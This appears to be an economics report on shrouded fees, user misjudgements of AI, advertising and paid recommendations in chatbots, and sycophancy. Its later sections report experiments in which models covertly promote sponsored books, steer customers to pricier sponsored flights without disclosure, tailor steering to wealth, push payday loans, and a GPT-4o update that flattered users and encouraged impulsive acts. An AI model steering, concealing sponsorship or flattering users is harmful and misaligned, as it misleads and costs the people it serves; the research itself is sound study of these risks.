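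Two papers from 2026 study such changes, one by Jiwon Yang on SB 478 and one by Ginger Zhe Jin, Liad Wagman and Jingyi Xing on short-term rentals. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, summarise both papers as finding that fee revenue shifts rather than disappears. Sellers collect some of the old fees through the price that buyers now see.

An earlier change in Europe shows in more detail how sellers adjust. In January 2019, after pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed to people browsing from the European Union. People browsing from elsewhere still saw the nightly rate first. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues compared an affected group with a less affected one over the same period, as the study of the CARD Act did. Cleaning fees fell by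 2 to 4%. Hosts who had never charged a cleaning fee raised their nightly prices by 5 to 6%.

Suppose one flat costs $100 a night plus $40 for cleaning, and a similar flat costs $110 with no cleaning fee. For a two-night stay, the first flat used to look $10 a night cheaper. Once the full price is shown, guests see that it costs $120 a night, so the second host can raise her price to $116 and still look cheaper. In *Cleanin' It Up*, a later version of the study, Tran, Madio and colleagues trace the increase to hosts who, like guests, had overlooked cleaning fees and set their prices by looking only at competitors' nightly rates.

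Showing full prices therefore helped the hosts who had hidden no fees, whereas an education campaign in Gabaix and Laibson's model would not help them. But guests who already preferred those hosts' flats ended up paying more. Guests gain from choosing better between flats, and from any price cuts that competition brings once everyone can see the total.

### Notices, labels and required prices

Whether disclosure helps depends largely on how much work it leaves to the buyer.

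If a company discloses something in its terms, the buyer has to open the document, find the clause, understand it and remember it when comparing products. When only one or two people in 1,000 open the document, a company can disclose nearly anything there without changing what its customers do.

A label at the moment of choice, such as a "Sponsored" tag beside a chatbot's recommendation, puts information where the buyer is already looking, but she still has to work out what it means for her decision. StubHub's fee disclosure was more precise than most labels because it gave the exact dollar amount before payment, yet buyers still spent more than when they saw full prices first. The disclosure came after they had compared the seats. A label shown during the comparison should work better, but the buyer may still need to do some arithmetic or know how far to discount a recommendation.

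When sellers are required to show the full price first, buyers don't have to work it out themselves. They can compare the prices they see, as they would have done anyway, and those prices now include the fees. Because the rule applies to every seller, an honest one no longer looks expensive next to its rivals. Shopping tools that calculate full prices already provide some of the same help without a law.

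Showing the full price first works only when the seller can calculate the charge in advance. The FTC's rule lets sellers leave out fees that nobody could know at the time of purchase, and its guide lists late-payment charges as a fee that may be left out. Gym memberships pose the same problem, because no advertised price can show a new member what she will end up paying per visit.

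## What users get wrong about AI systems

People know roughly what a hotel room or a gym is worth to them, even when they misjudge the bill or their own habits. An AI assistant is harder to judge, because one product drafts letters, checks contracts and recommends shoes, and may be good at only some of these. A user can be wrong about:

- how reliable the system is on the task at hand
- whose interests it serves, and whether it would choose what she would choose
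- what it costs, or which model is answering her
- how she will behave with it, including how much she will use it and whether she will check its answers

Experiments show that users often err in the same direction when they judge an AI system's reliability or predict its choices. There is less evidence on the other two beliefs.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost always add two numbers, but AI systems sometimes fail easy tasks and pass hard ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people still expect an AI that solves hard problems to solve easy ones. They gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

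Another 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve various problems. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, but difficulty lowered their predictions only about half as much as it did when others predicted human results. Seeing ChatGPT fail a problem lowered their confidence in it more if the problem was easy, and seeing it solve one raised their confidence more if the problem was hard.

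A second experiment gave people more chance to learn. Each of 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. With ten problems of each kind still to assign, the best plan was to use humans for the easy ones and the AI for the hard ones, which would give about 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

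Someone who sees an AI beat humans on hard problems may conclude that it is more able in general, and so must be better than them at easy problems too. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15% when they presented it as a "black box".

The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is useless, but a person might misread the question that way. An answer about baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 39% of those who saw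 the stranger mistakes did so, although most of Dewey's answers are very useful.

This pattern does not appear in every experiment. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people generate diagrams with an AI whose error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

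### How a better model can serve its users worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how misplaced trust can lead a user to make more mistakes with a model that is at least as good as another on every question. The first model can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who understands the first model asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes that the second can do all of mathematics, so she asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

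Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task to study how people generalise from an AI's answers. Participants saw how an AI had answered one question and said whether this changed their expectations about another. The researchers used these judgements to estimate how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It came last if they relied on a model only when 99% sure it was right, though the eight scores then ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

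Those models and the ranking are now out of date, but the problem could persist in newer models because it comes from uneven ability, not low ability. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Confident wording and long answers

An AI model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read answers from three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

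Participants were poor at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Given one of each at random, they would have rated the correct one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the AI was right much more often than it was. Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked a set on which the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, so people used to better answers would expect too much.

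Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at spotting errors. People also trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants judged the model's answers more accurately. Their own answers to the questions were still no better, because knowing that an answer is doubtful didn't tell them the right one.

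Changing the style alone may not help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation made much difference to how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' rewording probably helped because it informed people about the chance of error.

### Expecting AI to choose as you would

For many decisions, such as how much to give to charity or risk on an investment, the right choice depends on the person, so someone who leaves such a decision to an AI needs to know what it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine such decisions and then predict what an AI would choose for a human user, and paid them for accurate predictions.

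| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance to triple them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a game where each player gains by refusing | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also assumed the AI shared their tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more. He and colleagues expect this second error to last longer, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI, however good it becomes.

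Their theory implies that improving an AI can make a user worse off. Suppose a user finds research too much trouble, and without it she typically picks a donation $10 away from her ideal amount. An AI would always miss by $22, but she thinks its error is half what it really is, or $11, so she decides for herself. A new version misses by only $18. She thinks it misses by $9, so she lets it decide and ends up $18 from her ideal amount instead of about $10.

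The experiment tested only GPT-4o, which had no information about the person it was choosing for and answered without reasoning first. It doesn't show that anyone built the model to favour a seller. But a user who assumes that an AI shares her tastes has little reason to check its choices, which would make it easier for a company to steer her towards a paid recommendation.

### Costs, models and habits

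A user may not know which model produced an answer, and if the company bills her by the amount of text processed, she usually can't check the bill. The company saves on computing costs if she pays for a strong model and gets a weaker one. If she underestimates the bill, the amount above her estimate is a hidden price.

Users may also overestimate how carefully they will use the product. Suppose checking an AI's answer takes eight minutes and saves an average of ten minutes of trouble a week later. The check is worth doing, and a user may subscribe expecting to do it. But if she has a present bias of β = 0.75, she will count the ten minutes as only 7.5 when the time comes, which is less than the eight minutes the check takes, so she will skip it. The theory of present bias predicts this, but the experiments above did not test it.

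### Whether experience corrects these beliefs

Credit-card holders learn about late fees partly because the fees appear on their statements. A wrong answer from an AI comes with no such notice, and a user who lets the AI make a decision for her may never find out what she would have chosen herself.

Kevin He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better, or that they projected their own tastes onto it much less. But these people had chosen how much to use AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience. Dreyfuss and Raux gave their participants immediate feedback, and after 60 decisions many still used the AI for the wrong problems.

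Users may have a fair idea of where AI is useful and still misjudge how often it is wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. People tended to ask for AI help on the tasks where they later found it more useful, and talking to the AI made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. However, participants judged usefulness themselves, so this measure would not reveal errors they hadn't noticed.

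### A market for quacks

Spiegler's *The market for quacks* (2006) showed that patients who judge useless healers by a single story can be worse off when they have more healers to choose from.

Suppose a quarter of patients recover whether or not they are treated, and recovery is worth $100. Each patient hears about one past client of each healer and one person who did nothing. She believes that each option always produces the result she heard about. Doing nothing is free, and if several options seem to work, she takes the cheapest.

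A single healer can charge $100. He sells to the roughly 19% of patients (0.25 × 0.75) who hear that his client recovered and that the untreated person did not, so the average loss across all patients is $18.75. With two healers, each can still charge $100 to patients who have heard a success story only about him, and so earn $14.06 per patient in the market. Price competition leaves each with exactly that profit, so the average loss rises to $28.13. In general, if a share α recovers and there are n healers, the average loss is $100 × nα(1 − α)<sup>n</sup>.

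| Number of healers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per patient | $18.75 | $28.13 | $31.64 | $29.66 | $14.08 | $1.59 |

Each new healer gives patients another chance to hear a success story. Most patients hear several such stories only when there are many healers, and they then choose by price, which drives prices down.

As more sellers enter a market, they can delay the fall in price by offering different products. In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017), a set of lecture slides, tipsters with no skill sell predictions of horse races. In a race with ten horses, up to ten tipsters each back a different horse and charge the full value of a correct forecast. With 20 or more tipsters, the price can fall to zero.

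Competition can do lasting harm when sellers differ in quality. In *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth* (Szech, 2011), healers have some real skill, and patients choose the cheapest one they have heard a good story about. If better healers charge more, the cheapest recommended healer is also the worst of those recommended. In Szech's example, where quality is spread evenly, patients and healers together do worse once there are more than three healers.

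The market for chatbots resembles this one when users can't tell what caused a good result. Someone who gets a job after an AI wrote her cover letter may credit the letter for an offer she would have received anyway, and tell her friends that it worked.

Unlike quacks, however, chatbots often do help, so Szech's version fits them better. Many are also free to try as often as the user likes, so she need not rely on one story. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the chance that 20 answers contain no mistake is about 1%. But if she notices only one in ten of its mistakes, the chance that she sees none in 20 answers is about 67%. Free trials therefore teach her a lot about how reliable the chatbot is on recipes or computer code that she can test, and much less about how reliable it is on legal or medical advice.

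Repeated use does not drive out bad sellers completely, even when customers learn from it. In *Experts and quacks* (Sandford, 2010), some quacks always survive, and there are fewer experts when it is hard for customers to switch. Users may likewise find it hard to leave a chatbot that has stored months of their history.

### Which mistakes a seller will correct

Sellers have more reason to correct mistakes that keep customers away than mistakes that bring them in, and users of AI make both kinds.

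| What the user judges | Mistake that can profit the seller | Mistake that costs it sales |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Thinks the AI is right more often than it is | Thinks it can't do something it does well |
| Interests | Trusts advice that favours the seller | Rejects good advice as biased |
| Cost or model | Expects a smaller bill or a stronger model | Expects a larger bill or a weaker model |
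| Own behaviour | Buys a flat plan and uses it less than expected | Expects little use and never subscribes |

The right-hand mistakes should shrink without help from a regulator, because a company can profit by correcting them through free trials, published test results or explanations of its prices. Companies often profit by leaving the left-hand mistakes uncorrected. A company that explained how often chatbots make mistakes might put customers off its own product as well as its rivals'. A company with a much more accurate product would have a better reason to explain this, but only if users could tell that its product was more accurate.

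Dewey's two kinds of wrong answer were equally useless, but the more understandable kind kept more parents interested. A company could therefore gain users by making its errors seem more human, without making any answer more useful. Longer explanations could have a similar effect.

Business customers who measure results are harder to fool in this way than someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash and keeps no record of its errors. A company that sells AI to a hospital that audits every error, for example, may gain by having the AI admit uncertainty.

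A company may even create a mistake it profits from while correcting one that loses it money. If it shows its AI solving a very hard problem, people who doubted it learn that they were wrong. But Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that they will then expect too much of the AI on easier problems as well.

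## Advertising and paid recommendations in chat assistants

A company that offers a free chatbot can earn money by showing ads next to the answers. It could also take money to change the answers themselves. That would be steering: guiding a user towards an option because it earns the company money, not because it suits her. OpenAI shows ads next to ChatGPT's answers and promises that they don't affect the answers. Most of what researchers know about steering within answers comes from experiments in which they told a model to steer users.

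### Ads next to the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults see ads on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, but not on more expensive, business or school plans. The company labels each ad as sponsored and separates it from the answer. It chooses ads based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an ad but can't read the conversations. At launch, OpenAI didn't show ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, or to users it believed were under 18. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

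ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August. ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads, which were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

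The ads are also becoming more closely tied to the conversation. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model now infers what the user wants from several of her messages and runs the auction among advertisers. In September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), which cites Reuters. Because the user might be talking to the ad itself, a sponsored agent could be harder to separate from the answer than an ad in a labelled box.

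Other companies did this before OpenAI. Microsoft was already showing ads in its Bing chatbot when Tang, Sun and colleagues studied the practice in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads.

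Advertisers seem to be getting customers from ChatGPT. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer there than through search ads. That figure doesn't show whether those customers were glad they signed up, and OpenAI's figures contain no evidence that the ads made ChatGPT's answers worse.

### When the model does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of promoting products within an assistant's answers. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books each person saw were marked as sponsored.

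| How participants chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

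Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference on the search page and raised the rate only modestly in the chat. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Most participants scored zero, which was the score given to anyone who noticed no bias. When the model tried to persuade participants without hiding the attempt, only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias, though those who did could usually name the sponsored books.

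The models praised the sponsored books and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one than about each other book. But users were most likely to end up choosing a sponsored book when the model had added warnings to the other books or described them perfunctorily. When to use these techniques was left to the models, so this doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices. If they did, a user would have trouble spotting the persuasion, because a warning about a book looks like honest advice. The models rarely made outright false claims.

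These results suggest that ads like OpenAI's have much less influence than a paid answer would. The closest comparison is the chat that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. Its users chose sponsored books somewhat more often than chance predicts, but not significantly more often than people using the search page. The comparison is inexact because those books were unlabeled and appeared among the recommendations, whereas ChatGPT's ads appear outside the answer.

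### Why labels did so little

Participants in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than the group without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so labels may have helped a little. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

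A sponsorship label leaves the user to work out how far to discount a recommendation, and it may not appear next to the sentence that misleads her. If a chatbot criticises an unsponsored book to promote a sponsored one, the criticism has no label. Some models have presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Users may also miss the label. In a study by Tang and colleagues, some of the 179 participants used a chatbot that worked product ads into its answers. Among those whose chatbot also displayed a notice about the ads, 49% noticed no ads. People who got ads without a notice rated the answers as more credible and helpful than people who got no ads did. Once they learned about the ads, participants called the practice manipulative.

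### Did the readers end up with worse books?

After choosing a book, participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. So people who had been talked into a sponsored book seemed to value it about as much as people who had chosen for themselves.

This doesn't show that steering is harmless, because the experiment removed the main reason to expect harm. The books came from readers' lists of the best of the decade, and the chatbot drew its suggestions from the closest matches to each request. Since the computer picked the sponsored books at random, they were as good on average as the rest. A real advertiser buys promotion because it makes money on each sale, and it may make more if the product is overpriced or poor. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka's theory predicts that firms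 will promote inferior products for this reason.

The $1 offer is also a crude measure. It shows whether a person who hasn't read a book thinks it is worth more than a dollar. If the chatbot has persuaded her that a dull book is wonderful, she will keep the book. Most participants preferred $1 to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many of them had little to lose from a bad choice.

Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted their book changed their minds. The drop was just as large in the group that had seen labels all along. Almost nobody who had used the search page changed their mind.

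### A flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which following the sponsored advice would cost the user money. They had 23 models act as a travel assistant on a booking site and asked them, in mild terms, to favour certain airlines. For a customer who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $699.

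Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently. The models were also responding to a company's request for favourable treatment, and the results don't show how often companies make such requests.

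Customers who seemed well off got worse advice. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to people such as neurosurgeons and lawyers, and 48.6% of the time to people such as fast-food and warehouse workers. But the richer customers wanted to attend a concert or visit friends, while the poorer ones had an urgent problem at home, so the models may have been responding partly to the reason for the trip.

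*Just Ask for a Table*, a later study by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), isolated the effect of wealth by telling GPT-3.5, a much older model, how much money the customer had. The model recommended the expensive flight 10 to 15% of the time to someone with $500 and about 90% of the time to someone with $200,000. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. The model seems to have based its recommendations on what customers could afford, much as a shop charges more to people who will pay more, except that these customers had not agreed to pay extra for anything.

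In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight, and on average the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsor less than most models, almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the sponsored flight. The models rarely hid the price, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights.

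Ten models were also asked to promote two payday lenders, but only when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine recommended the lenders in at least 60% of conversations with people in financial trouble, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The evidence on payday loans suggests that first-time borrowers may not realise how long they will stay in debt. They are probably also more likely than experienced borrowers to ask a chatbot what to do.

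### One sentence that informed users can add

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53% of the time. When the customer also asked for a neutral table comparing every flight, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rates fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

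Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, brought the open models down to 2.4%, so the table may not have caused most of the reduction. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, at 20.1%.

An informed user can therefore avoid the steering with a few seconds of typing and reading, but an uninformed user doesn't know there is anything to avoid. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more than the other one, taking the middle of each price range. If customers always booked what an open model recommended, they would overpay by about $350 on average without the extra sentence and by about $7.50 with it.

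The request worked well for flights because the cheaper flight was just as good and the assistant had information on both. Someone choosing a laptop can't simply ask for the cheapest, because it may not be as good. If the company has left a good product off the list, a table won't include it.

A company could also steer customers through the questions its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of two pairs of headphones. One is more comfortable, the other is better in some other way, such as sound, and their batteries are equally good. If the company wants to sell the comfortable pair, its assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A customer who cares most about sound answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends the comfortable pair.

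In Li's simulation, one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, even though the model that made the final recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored. The customers were also simulated, and the effect appeared only when Li told the model asking the questions to leave out the rival product's main strength. A milder hint that the company would benefit had no effect. Still, the result shows that keeping advertisers away from the final recommendation may not be enough to keep it neutral.

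### What a free plan changes

Like the free apps described earlier, a free chatbot can't lower its price any further. If a firm earns more from steering a user than it spends serving them, competition can't make it pass the difference on to users through a lower price.

Suppose three companies offer similar chatbots. A chatbot costs $3 a month per user to run and is worth $20 a month to each user. Steering users toward paid recommendations costs each of them $9 a month in bad purchases, and for simplicity the company collects all of it. All three companies give the chatbot away, so they make $6 a month on each user. Each company has a third of the users, so it earns $2 a month for every user in the market.

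If users can't avoid the steering, one of the companies should expose it. Users would then understand that the free chatbots really cost $9 a month. The company that exposed it could charge slightly less than that, stop steering, and win the whole market, earning almost $6 per user instead of $2. Competition from its rivals would then bring the price down towards $3.

Now suppose that an informed user can avoid the steering by asking for a table, which takes effort she values at $1 a month. The honest company can't charge her more than $1, but its costs are $3. By exposing the steering, it would teach its rivals' users how to get a better deal and win none of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. An easy way for informed users to protect themselves can leave everyone else worse protected, because the honest company has no reason to warn them.

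The free plan in this example covers its costs as long as at least a third of users are naive, since each naive user brings in $9 and every user costs $3. The informed users get a free chatbot that the naive ones pay for. Maier and colleagues want schools to teach people to ask for comparison tables. That would help those who learn, but companies would still have a reason to steer the rest until most users have learned.

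The price floor is less strict for chat assistants than for mutual funds because companies can also compete for free users by offering better service. OpenAI says ads help pay for faster and more capable free plans. If rivals spend their ad money this way, users get some of it back as extra messages or a stronger model. People who can tell when an answer is paid for would benefit most, because they would get the better service without making the bad purchases.

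### Working out who is naive

So far the chatbot has treated naive and informed users alike. A company would earn more if it could tell them apart. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) studied firms that tailor their offers to how likely each person is to be naive.

Their opening example is a bank account that costs the bank nothing to provide. A sophisticated customer makes two overdrafts a month if they are free, one if they cost $1 each, and none if they cost $2. A naive customer plans to do the same but makes two more by mistake, for instance by mistiming a bill. With free overdrafts, the account is worth $5 a month to either customer. The table applies their formulas to a bank where half the customers are naive.

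| | Fee per overdraft | Sophisticated customer's gain | Naive customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, same offer for all | $1 | $0 | −$2 |
| One bank, separate offers | $0 or $2 | $0 | −$4 |
| Competing banks, same offer for all | $1 | $5.50 | $3.50 |
| Competing banks, separate offers | $0 or $2 | $5 | $3 |

A high overdraft fee brings in money from customers' mistakes but discourages useful overdrafts, so the bank has to make the rest of the account cheaper to attract customers. The bank charges $2 to a customer it knows will make mistakes, but compromises on $1 when it doesn't know who is naive.

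Naive and sophisticated customers both lose when banks can tell them apart, even though competing banks give back all the money they make from customers' mistakes, partly by paying people to open an account. Naive customers give up overdrafts they would have found useful, and sophisticated customers no longer get a share of the money made from naive customers' mistakes.

Telling customers apart can reduce waste in other markets. If the only waste is the trouble that informed people take to avoid a charge, a firm that recognises them can eliminate it by dropping the charge for them. A chatbot could similarly give straight answers to people who would have asked for a table anyway. But telling customers apart doesn't make everyone better off in any of Heidhues and Kőszegi's cases.

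Some evidence suggests that lenders aim worse offers at people who are more likely to misunderstand them. In *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014) cite two studies. Gurun, Matvos and Seru found that lenders advertised more expensive mortgages to less sophisticated groups. Schoar and Ru found that credit-card offers to less educated people had low introductory rates but high late fees and penalty rates. But a person's education or group doesn't show what they believe about a loan, and Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

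Researchers suggested in 2014 that the complexity of the words in a person's emails might reveal how naive that person is. A chatbot has much more evidence, because users tell it what they don't understand, and their replies show whether they ask for alternatives, question a recommendation or accept its first suggestion. Tang and colleagues' chatbot built profiles of its users' interests, demographics and personality from at most 30 minutes of conversation. Wu and colleagues' models changed their advice based on a customer's job and reason for travelling, although nobody had told them to.

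Predicting which people are naive may be harder than it sounds, as Miller and colleagues found with newspaper readers. They didn't use conversations to make their predictions, so a chatbot might do better, but nobody has shown that it would.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI or any other chatbot company looks for naive users. OpenAI says it has safeguards against narrow targeting and tries to keep ads out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable. But a system trained to show ads where they lead to the most sales might learn to show certain ads to people who tend to regret buying, even if the company never meant to find naive users.

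### Reputation and rivals without ads

OpenAI could lose a lot of subscription revenue if it breaks its promise about answers. At the end of August, its ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the average user brought in less than $1 a year through ads. The figure is higher for users who see ads, because many don't. But a subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, which is more than 240 average users bring in through ads, and she might leave if she thought advertisers could buy influence over the answers. OpenAI's incentive to keep its promise will weaken if ad revenue grows much faster than subscriptions.

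Reputation also restrains a company only if people find out what it is doing. In March 2026 OpenAI said that ads had not reduced users' trust and that few people dismissed them. Users may have seen the ads and not minded, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some may not have noticed them. Few of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed that a chatbot was actively selling to them, so ordinary users probably wouldn't notice if a company did this quietly.

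An ad-free rival can attract people who already worry about ads without explaining steering to everyone else. But it still has to pay for its free users, usually by giving them less or persuading more of them to subscribe. OpenAI competes for the same worried customers with its own ad-free plans. As these customers leave the free plan, the remaining users are more likely to be naive, which makes steering them more profitable.

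Outside researchers can detect paid recommendations more easily than users can, because they can send the same request hundreds of times, as Wu and colleagues did, and check whether the answers favour companies that advertise. This would be much harder if a chatbot steered only the people who seemed unlikely to notice, because researchers would have to write like those people for long enough that the chatbot treated them the same way.

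## Chatbots that flatter their users

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. It adds nothing to the bill, but it can harm users much as a hidden fee does, because they may not notice that they are getting a worse product. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a weak business plan and it tells her the plan is excellent. She has received bad advice, and she may rate it more highly than she would have rated good advice.

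Flattery has a hidden downside for users who mistake agreement for good judgement, or who don't notice how it changes their decisions, but not for someone who wants cheering up after a bad day and knows that this is what she is getting.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

Companies shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

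Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. A company can therefore end up with a flattering chatbot unintentionally by giving users' approval a little more weight.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

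The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

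OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT began to flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users complained, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it.

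The trial worked like a small market in which users tried different versions of the chatbot and came back more often to the more flattering one. But the flattery was too crude to miss, so users complained and OpenAI restored an earlier version. A milder update might have raised daily use without annoying anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that even the restored version was among those Sam Altman had called too sycophantic.

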